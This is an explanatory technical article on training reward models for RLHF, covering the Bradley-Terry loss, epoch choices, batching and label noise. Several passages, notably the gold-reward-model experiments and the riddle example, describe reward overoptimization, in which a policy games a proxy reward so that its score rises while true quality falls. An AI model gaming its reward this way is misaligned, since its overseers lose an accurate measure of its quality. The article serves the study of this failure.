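# Training a reward model for RLHF: epochs, overfitting, margins, centering and ensembles

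## What a reward model learns and how the policy uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Most people can say which of two answers is better, even though few could write down a formula for a good one, so RLHF starts by having people choose between answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, and it can score far more answers than people could read. Training then changes the language model, known in reinforcement learning (RL) as the policy, so that its responses get higher scores.

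The method took its present form in two OpenAI papers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which labelers write answers to about 13,000 prompts and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. The result is the starting policy. Labelers then rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer, which produces word probabilities, with one that returns a single number. They train this model on the comparisons,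 usually for a single pass. Finally, they train the policy with RL on prompts that need no human labels.

The cycle can repeat with new comparisons from the improved policy, but Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from the supervised policies. When a reward model is trained on an early policy's outputs and then used to score a later policy's outputs, the mismatch causes much of what goes wrong in RLHF.

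Human disagreement limits a reward model's measured accuracy. In the 2022 work by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those labelers 72.4% of the time and the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. An accuracy of about 70% on such data is therefore close to the rate at which labelers agree with each other. A model that matches people this closely can still have a systematic fault. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries by minimal edits. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases, and human evaluators preferred it 84.1% of the time. But the model had learned to favor length along with quality. When the edits made the summary shorter, it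 preferred the improved version in only 62.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for people.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Reward modelling borrows one that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952: every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, gives the steps from there to the loss. Write each strength as exp(score), divide top and bottom by the chosen response's term, and the probability becomes

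P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)) = sigmoid(gap),

where the reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training looks for the parameters under which the labelers' actual choices are most probable, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(gap).

| Reward gap | Probability given to the human's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
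| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 |

A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, the same as a 50/50 prediction. When the model ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap between the scores always lowers the loss, though never to zero. Each further point of gap adds nearly a full point of loss if the ranking is wrong.

Accuracy and log loss can therefore disagree. Suppose two reward models each rank 70% of unseen pairs correctly, but the score gap is always 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, whether the ranking is right or wrong. The first has an average loss of 0.61, while the second, more confident model has a loss of 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning a 50% probability to every pair.

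The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. So the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores.

### What the policy does with the scores

If RL did nothing but raise the score, the policy could drift into text that no labeler ever judged. The standard objective therefore charges for distance:

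maximise the average of r(x, y) − beta · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting policy's probability for it. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

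This objective has an exact solution:

ideal policy(y | x) = starting policy(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it in a few lines. Dividing the objective by beta and flipping its sign leaves a quantity to minimise, the average of log(policy / starting policy) − r/beta. Gathered under one logarithm, this is the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal policy, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide.

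The exponential makes the solution sensitive to small differences in score. Suppose the starting policy writes two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1. With beta at 1, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other, and with beta at 0.1 it writes it about 22,000 times as often. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect, because dividing by Z(x) cancels it.

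No one can compute Z(x) over all possible texts, so practitioners train toward the ideal policy using sampled responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which both OpenAI papers used, has the policy write responses and raises the probability of those that score better than expected, while limiting how much each update can change that probability. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected score. Ouyang and colleagues initialized it from the reward model's weights. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and, in its original form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

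Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights. The starting policy writes n responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This selection produces a new distribution over responses, whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though papers had stated it as the exact value for years. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain duplicates, as with long answers, but can be far off for one-word answers. It gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so large increases in n produce small increases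 in distance.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overfitting and overoptimization are different failures with similar names, and even Stiennon and colleagues wrote "overfits" in a caption about overoptimization. Overfitting happens while the reward model trains, when it improves on its training pairs but gets worse on held-out pairs. Overoptimization happens while the policy trains, when its score on the reward model keeps rising but its true quality falls. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert explains that the two curves in overfitting measure the same task on different data, while those in overoptimization measure different things, a proxy and the real aim.

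A reward model can overfit without misleading the policy, and the reverse can also happen. An overfitted reward model may do little harm when it is only used to pick the best of four responses, because such light selection can still raise quality when the ranking is poor. But a reward model whose held-out loss fell until the last step of training can still mislead a policy in a long RL run. Its held-out pairs came from the same early policies as its training pairs, so a good result on them carries little information about the unusual responses that RL will find later.

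The two are still related, because the errors a reward model picks up from a finite sample are among those a policy can exploit. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic isolated these errors in a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts. They split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and ran RL against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in score on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This design detects only errors specific to one half of the data. If labelers in both halves favoured long answers, both reward models would learn that preference and their scores would rise together.

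In their 2020 summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with different values of beta and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

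### The gold-reward-model experiment

Tracing that rise and fall precisely with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a gold reward model. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work of Ouyang and colleagues. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most later experiments on overoptimization copy this design.

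With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

RL: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a measures how fast quality rises at first, and b measures how strongly it then declines. (Gao and colleagues write alpha and beta, but this beta is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, with a height of a²/4b, so halving b doubles both the peak's distance and its height. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running n as high as 60,000, where it still held. The RL formula had no comparable test, and it fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

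Larger proxy reward models did better. For RL, the same value of a fit every reward model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss close to chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

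PPO moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at any given KL divergence surprisingly did not improve, and the policy only stopped earlier. The penalty also widened the difference between proxy and gold score, which is hard to reconcile with Lambert's statement that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues' warning that their result may depend on their hyperparameters deserves weight here.

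Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, only half of each gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold score, but the gold score would never fall.

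One example shows both the effect and the limits of the method. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than "A sponge" but the gold model scored at −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer.

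Such an experiment treats the scores of a simulated judge, the gold model, as the truth, so it can't measure how far those scores are from what people want. The gold model is also more consistent than human labelers, who sometimes contradict themselves. It came from the same family of pretrained models as the proxies, so its errors may be more similar to theirs than a person's would be. The shape of the curves is probably more trustworthy than the KL value at which they peak.

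*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) ran a larger version of the experiment and added the missing scaling law for the amount of data. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score achievable with a proxy grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for a straight line in M. Only the larger proxies separated the first two fits. The paper's theory implies that the useful KL budget grows like log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. These results need some caution because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so M grew only through added prompts, and the smallest dataset covered just two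 prompts. The study also didn't train a policy, but used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal policy.

### Where scalar reward models remain in use

Lambert still describes Bradley-Terry models as the basis of most preference tuning, but by 2026 rewards also come from other sources. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, which gives a verifiable reward. For other tasks, a language model can act as a judge and grade the response against written criteria. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, orders its RL stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward. Reasoning and code with verifiable rewards come first, followed by instruction following under a model judge, three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. The RLHF stage covers open-ended quality, where no checker exists,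 and it raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues call the reward in this stage a judge as well. A trained scalar model is an alternative that needs only one pass over a response and writes no text, but it is fully subject to the risk of gaming that led them to put this stage last.

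## Setting the number of epochs and building the batches

Most practitioners train a scalar reward model for only one epoch, or one pass through the comparisons, even though human labels are expensive and a second pass takes only computing time. Lambert describes a single epoch as the most common practice and gives overfitting as the reason. Most of the evidence for this rule comes from one-sentence reports in papers on other topics. When researchers tested it directly in 2025, a second epoch often helped, as long as the learning rate was low.

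### How one epoch became the default

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarization reward models for one epoch. They tried at least seven learning rates (which set the size of each weight update) and between three and ten random seeds, but did not report training for longer.

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues gave the reason that later papers repeat for avoiding multiple epochs. They trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The learning rate peaked at 9e-6 (0.000009) and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs "quickly overfit the model", and the loss on held-out comparisons clearly got worse. They published no curve for this, so readers can't tell how far the loss rose, how soon it started rising, or whether accuracy fell with it.

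In 2023, Meta also settled on one epoch for the reward models used to train its Llama 2 chat models, after its researchers saw longer training overfit in earlier experiments. They too reported this in a sentence, without a curve.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained its Bradley-Terry models for one epoch because more led to overfitting. It trained its regression models, which predict the annotators' numerical ratings instead of their choices, for two. A third kind of model, which works with the annotators' written justifications, barely changed between one epoch and two. The one-epoch limit may therefore be due more to the Bradley-Terry loss than to reward modelling in general. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the choice of two epochs for regression followed an earlier paper.

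By 2025, papers were citing earlier work to justify training for one epoch. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model to judge edited responses. With only about 3,000 training cases, a second epoch would have been an obvious thing to try, but the paper kept to one, citing earlier reports of overfitting, including a 2024 paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training with yes-or-no judgments, also cites earlier work for this decision. It limits every other scalar reward model to one epoch as well, for a fair comparison with Bradley-Terry. The comparison is fair in computing time, but if the other losses tolerate more epochs, a limit chosen for Bradley-Terry puts them at a disadvantage.

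Wang and colleagues trained for a single epoch of 94 updates and saved the model every ten updates. Validation loss was lowest at update 80. This is weak evidence that one pass is about enough. The validation set was 5% of the data, or about 160 cases, so the difference between updates 80 and 90 could easily be chance. The run also ended after one epoch, so it can't show what a second pass, with its own learning-rate schedule, would have done.

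The rule doesn't extend to generative reward models, which output their judgments as text. *RLBFF* trains these models for three epochs. They learn through RL on text they sample themselves, so a second pass over the same prompts doesn't repeat the same training examples.

### Keeping a prompt's comparisons in one batch

Even a single pass over the data can contain a lot of repetition. When a labeler ranks K responses, each response appears in K−1 of the resulting pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted within the first pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset.

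Ranking K = 9 responses to a prompt yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. After shuffling, the pairs end up in different batches, so up to eight separate updates use the same response and up to 36 use the same prompt. One epoch over the pairs is therefore closer to eight epochs over the text of the responses.

The pairs also hold less information than their number suggests, because some follow from others. If the labeler put A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing new. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 independent yes-or-no choices.

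Ouyang and colleagues therefore treat all pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put 64 prompts in a batch, each with its four to nine ranked responses.
2. Run the reward model once on each response, which gives K scores per prompt.
3. Form all the pairs from these scores, leaving out ties, and compute the Bradley-Terry loss for each.
4. Average the losses within each prompt, then over the prompts, and update the weights once.

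If every prompt has nine responses, a batch of 64 prompts contains 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons but only 576 responses. Without averaging within each prompt, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of 6.

The effect on a single response is easy to work out. For one pair, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 − sigmoid(gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. In a grouped batch, the total push on the score of response i is

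push on i = [sum over responses ranked below i of (1 − sigmoid(sᵢ − sⱼ)) − sum over responses ranked above i of (1 − sigmoid(sⱼ − sᵢ))] / (K(K−1)/2),

where sᵢ is the score of response i and sⱼ that of the response it meets. Suppose all nine scores start out equal. The best response gets an upward push of 8 × 0.5 / 36, about 0.11, and the worst gets the same push downward. The fifth gets four pushes up and four down, which cancel, so the update leaves its score where it is. With shuffled pairs, the model would raise the score of that fifth response in some updates and lower it in others, and each time it could learn something about that particular text that has no bearing on quality.

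Grouping also saves computation. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and scoring each pair separately takes 72 runs of the model, compared with nine runs if each response is scored once. For K responses, grouping cuts the number of runs by a factor of K−1.

Ouyang and colleagues write that grouping removed the overfitting and gave much better validation accuracy and log loss, but they give no figures. They also don't separate two effects of grouping, which stops a response from coming back in later updates and can also reduce the number of updates. With 64 prompts per batch, 33,000 prompts take about 516 updates. With 64 shuffled pairs per batch and nine responses to every prompt, they would take more than 18,000. Shuffling pairs into very large batches would keep the repetition but take few updates, and Ouyang and colleagues don't report that case.

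Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of repetition. Each of their cases has one good edit, which appears in one pair with a bad edit and in another with the unedited response. Putting both pairs in the same batch gave slightly lower validation loss and slightly higher accuracy than putting them in separate batches. A small gain is about what one would expect when a response appears twice instead of eight times. Grouping pairs by prompt makes no difference in a dataset with one pair per prompt.

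### The test of two and three epochs

The most direct evidence on longer training comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Lambert, whose textbook records the one-epoch convention. RewardBench 2 is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five domains, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth uses questions with several right answers. The overall score is the average over the domains.

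Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models. In the first experiments, they varied the number of epochs for two base models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The comparisons came from 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged for the Tulu project and 80,000 pairs that the company Skywork had selected from existing datasets.

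| Base model | Comparisons | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 1e-6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 3e-6 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 2e-5 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 3e-6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | 3e-6 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs gave the best score in four of the five settings. The exception was the highest learning rate, where each further epoch lowered the score by about three points. A third epoch never improved the score, and Malik and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments.

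The gains of 0.3 and 1.1 points in the last two rows could be noise, because two reward models elsewhere in the study with the same listed base model, data, learning rate and epoch count scored 60.0 and 59.1. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points in the first two rows probably aren't noise. Malik and colleagues also note that, of the best models for each of eighteen combinations of base model and data, eight had trained for two epochs. The other ten had trained for one, so a second epoch is compatible with a good model, but this result doesn't favour two epochs over one.

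Some of the gain from a second epoch may only compensate for a low learning rate. On the Tulu data, two epochs at 1e-6 scored 60.1 and one epoch at 3e-6 scored 60.0, so tripling the rate helped about as much as doubling the epochs. Two epochs at 3e-6 scored 63.5, higher than any single-epoch run in the sweep on that model and data. But the sweep tested no rates between 3e-6 and 2e-5, a nearly sevenfold gap that includes the range Ouyang and colleagues used. One epoch at 6e-6 or 9e-6 might have matched the two-epoch score.

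When Malik and colleagues then used some of the reward models for RL, the number of epochs made almost no difference. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and averaged the results over nine tasks, on which the starting policy scored 54.1. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses on a separate set of tasks. The first two rows below share a base model, learning rate and data, as do the last two.

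| Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 1e-6 | 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2e-5 | 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 2e-5 | 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model in the last row had lost almost six points on the benchmark and 3.5 in best-of-16 selection, yet it trained a policy nearly as good as the others. This is only partly reassuring, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. If a policy later got worse by overoptimizing against a bad reward model, the figures wouldn't show it.

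Other developers had trained for more than one epoch before this sweep. Malik and colleagues list four earlier works that got strong results with two or more, including Skywork's first reward models, which score 73.1 and 75.8 on RewardBench 2. They add that recent releases trained for several epochs don't discuss the experiments behind that decision. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) also trains for two epochs, on Skywork's data at a learning rate of 2e-6, without discussing why. Developers have chosen both one epoch and several without much published testing.

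### Why the results differ

Ouyang and colleagues judged by log loss, while Malik and colleagues measured how often the right response scored highest. Both findings can be right, because log loss also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a second epoch raises a reward model's accuracy from 70% to 71% but widens the gap between the two responses' scores from 1 to 2 in every pair, including the pairs it ranks wrongly. The log loss then rises from 0.61 to 0.71, which looks like overfitting even though the ranking has improved.

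In InstructGPT's supervised stage, the loss on held-out text began to rise after one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 epochs because the responses kept improving, both by the reward model's score and in human ratings. They don't describe a similar check for the reward model. It would have required running RL with a one-epoch and a two-epoch reward model and comparing the resulting policies.

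Learning rate is the next best-supported explanation, because Malik and colleagues varied it while holding the model and data fixed. The second epoch added 2.9 points at 1e-6 and removed 2.7 at 2e-5. Ouyang and colleagues trained at 9e-6, between the two, so their warning doesn't contradict this sweep. They found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% hardly mattered, but they tested this within one epoch and over a much narrower range than the sweep's twentyfold one.

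The number of updates in an epoch depends on the dataset size and the batch size. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a single epoch at a learning rate of 1e-5, with about 700,000 pairs and batches of 256, which makes roughly 2,700 updates. The two epochs in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, with 80,000 pairs and batches of 32, make about 5,000 updates, and the one epoch of Ouyang and colleagues makes about 516.

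With Adam, the usual optimizer, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate, so the number of updates times the peak rate roughly indicates how far the weights can move. By this measure, the two-epoch run went about twice as far as that of Ouyang and colleagues, and the one-epoch run on 700,000 pairs went about six times as far. Moving the weights a long way on fresh data is different from moving them equally far on repeated data. But this can't fully explain the results, because a second epoch would have brought Ouyang and colleagues to about the same distance as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, and they saw rapid overfitting.

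The labels may explain part of the remainder. The InstructGPT labelers often disagreed, so a model that memorizes their labels memorizes many that another person would reverse. A single model judged the Tulu pairs, probably more consistently, which would leave less noise to memorize in a second epoch. None of these studies tested this by training on the same responses with both kinds of labels.

Epoch counts are hard to compare across batching methods. One epoch over shuffled pairs from rankings of nine responses can show the model each response eight times, while two epochs over grouped rankings show it each response twice. Near-identical prompts make the comparison even harder, because the model sees similar text repeatedly even if each pair occurs only once. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and took no more than 200 from any one user.

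It is also unclear how many epochs to use with adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed. With fewer trainable weights, a model may memorize less in each pass. Adapter training also usually uses a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues varied the base model, data, learning rate and epochs but did not test adapters, so only the advice to measure carries over from their results.

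### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to split off a held-out set, because every later decision depends on it. All pairs from one prompt must go to the same side of the split. If a trainer instead sets aside 5% of the pairs at random, from rankings of nine responses, each response in a held-out pair also appears in seven other pairs, nearly all of them in the training set. The model has then trained on both responses, and may have learned that one beats a third response that in turn beats the other. It can get the held-out pair right from memorized comparisons, so the validation loss will stay low while the model overfits. Ouyang and colleagues split by user, which is stricter, since one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. Without user records, a trainer can remove near-duplicate prompts and split by prompt.

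The held-out set must also be large enough to detect the differences being measured. With 1,000 independent pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.65 points takes around 5,000 pairs. Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs is more precise because much of the noise is common to both. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so 36 pairs from one ranking provide much less information than 36 from different prompts.

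A sensible first run uses grouped batches and one epoch. For full fine-tuning of a model with around 8 billion parameters, learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-5 are worth trying, based on published settings. *RLBFF* searched between 1e-6 and 3e-6. The sweep by Malik and colleagues did best at 3e-6 but tested nothing near 6e-6, so that value is worth including too. Repeating the best setting with another seed shows how much results can vary by chance. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that both the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer affected their results.

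The trainer should evaluate the model about ten times per epoch, as Wang and colleagues did, because a single measurement at the end can't show whether the model is still improving or peaked halfway. Each evaluation should record log loss, accuracy, and the average size of the gap between the two scores in a pair.

- If log loss and accuracy are both still improving at the end, the model has probably trained too little, and a higher learning rate or a second epoch is worth trying.
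- If log loss rises while accuracy holds or improves, the ranking is intact but the scores have spread too far apart. RL would then behave as if the KL penalty were weaker.
- If both get worse, the run was too long or the learning rate too high.

Testing a second epoch requires a separate run, because the learning-rate schedule depends on the planned length. With the cosine schedule of Ouyang and colleagues, the learning rate at the end of the first epoch is 10% of its peak in a one-epoch run but 55% in a two-epoch run. The halfway checkpoint of the two-epoch run is therefore a poor substitute for a finished one-epoch model and will usually look worse. Extending a finished one-epoch run doesn't work well either, because the second epoch would either stay at a tenth of the peak rate or begin with a sudden jump in the rate. A fair comparison uses complete runs, each with its own schedule and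 its own best learning rate.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* avoids part of this problem by keeping the learning rate constant after ten warm-up updates and saving a checkpoint every ten updates. With a constant rate, the model after 500 updates is the same whether the trainer planned for 500 or 1,000, so one long run is enough to test every saved stopping point. However, the final model doesn't get the small updates at the end of a decaying schedule, which often lower the loss a little.

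With a large set of comparisons and a learning rate near 1e-5, one epoch is still safer. At 3e-6 or below, a two-epoch run is also worth trying, and worth keeping if it improves held-out results by more than the difference between seeds. Nothing in the sweep supports running a third epoch.

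## Why repeated passes overfit, and remedies that allow more of them

During the first epoch, every batch is new to the reward model, so its loss on a batch before the update is a fair estimate of its loss on unseen pairs. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every batch, so the training loss partly measures how well it has memorized the labels. The usual sign of this memorization is a sudden drop in training loss at the start of the second epoch with no matching drop on held-out pairs.

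### How the gap grows too wide

For each pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap has size 1 − sigmoid(gap), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. A model that ranks every training pair in agreement with its label can therefore keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states a similar theorem for two losses used to train on graded preferences. When a model can fit all the training labels, these losses have unbounded solutions unless the trainer adds a penalty.

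Disagreement among labelers ought to stop this growth. Suppose 75% of labelers prefer response A to response B. The model predicts exactly 75% when the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. At that gap, each label for A contributes a gradient of 0.25 toward a larger gap, and each label for B contributes 0.75 toward a smaller one. There are three labels for A for every one for B, so the gradients cancel and the gap stops growing.

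Most datasets, however, have only one label per pair, so disagreement shows up only across similar pairs. For example, the responses in four pairs may differ in quality in the same way, but three pairs have one label and the fourth has the opposite one. On the first pass, the model can't tell the pairs apart, so the opposing label limits the reward gaps it learns for the other three. On later passes, it can fit the fourth label separately by learning details of wording that occur only in that pair. The gaps on the other three can then grow without that limit.

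Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, write out the difference between the loss that training should minimise and the one it does minimise. If annotators prefer A with probability p, the expected loss is

−p · log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−gap).

With one label, for A, training minimises only −log sigmoid(gap). Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − p) · gap, so the error grows in proportion to the gap. With p at 75%, the numbers are:

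| Reward gap | Training loss with one label, for A | Expected log loss on new labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.599 | 75% |
| 1.10 | 0.288 | 0.562 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.018 | 75% |

As the gap grows from 1.10 to 4, the training loss falls almost to zero while the loss on new labels nearly doubles. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model still ranks A first. Past a gap of about 2.4, the model's log loss on new labels is worse than that of a model that gives every pair 50%. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and beta is 1, the ideal policy writes A three times as often as B at a gap of 1.10 and 55 times as often at a gap of 4. In this example, dividing all scores by 3.6 would bring the gap back to about 1.10 and fix the problem, because only the scale of the scores is wrong.

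Collecting enough labels to estimate p directly costs too much. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a true probability of 70% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 81 annotations of the same pair.

Wrong labels can damage the ranking as well as the scale. When the model scores the better response three points higher, a correct label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.047 on the score difference, while a wrong label produces one of 0.953 in the opposite direction, twenty times as large. As the model learns the easy pairs, the mislabelled ones therefore supply a growing share of the gradient. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model separates every pair correctly by three points, that 5% supplies slightly more than half of the total gradient magnitude, and in further passes the model largely memorizes the wrong labels.

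The effect carries over to the policy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on clean labels and another after flipping 30% of the labels at random, then ran PPO against each. A separate reward model served as the gold judge. With the noisy reward model, the policy's gold score fell late in training and the policy moved further from its starting point in KL. Its win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for the policy trained with the clean reward model. Random flips are harsher than real label noise, though, because real labelers disagree mostly about close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm.

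### Rare comparisons

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) blame both overfitting and overoptimization on how the loss handles rare comparisons. Their example has three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 has a 73% chance of beating either of the others in a single comparison. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

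The thousand comparisons put the gap between options 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1. The single comparison of options 1 and 3 has only one label, so the loss keeps falling as that gap widens in the label's direction. If option 3 won the comparison, which has a 27% chance, its score rises without limit and a policy with no KL penalty always chooses it, for a true score of 0. In the other 73% of cases the order is right, but the gap still grows without limit.

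Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of the example. For any number n of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with a probability of at least 9%, the fully trained model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison has a probability of 1/n of being between options 1 and 3. The chance that this pair occurs exactly once is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 36%, and the chance that its label then favors the option with the lower true score is more than 26%. The product of the two is just over 9%.

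The theorem holds only if the gap becomes infinite, and real training stops long before that. With a thousand comparisons, a wrong gap of 10 would add only about 0.007 to the expected log loss, because only one comparison in a thousand involves that pair. Isolated pairs like this are therefore a weak explanation for the visible rise in held-out loss after one or two epochs, but a better one for overoptimization. RL can make option 3 common in the policy's output however rare it was in the comparisons, and this can happen even if the gap is small, as long as the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

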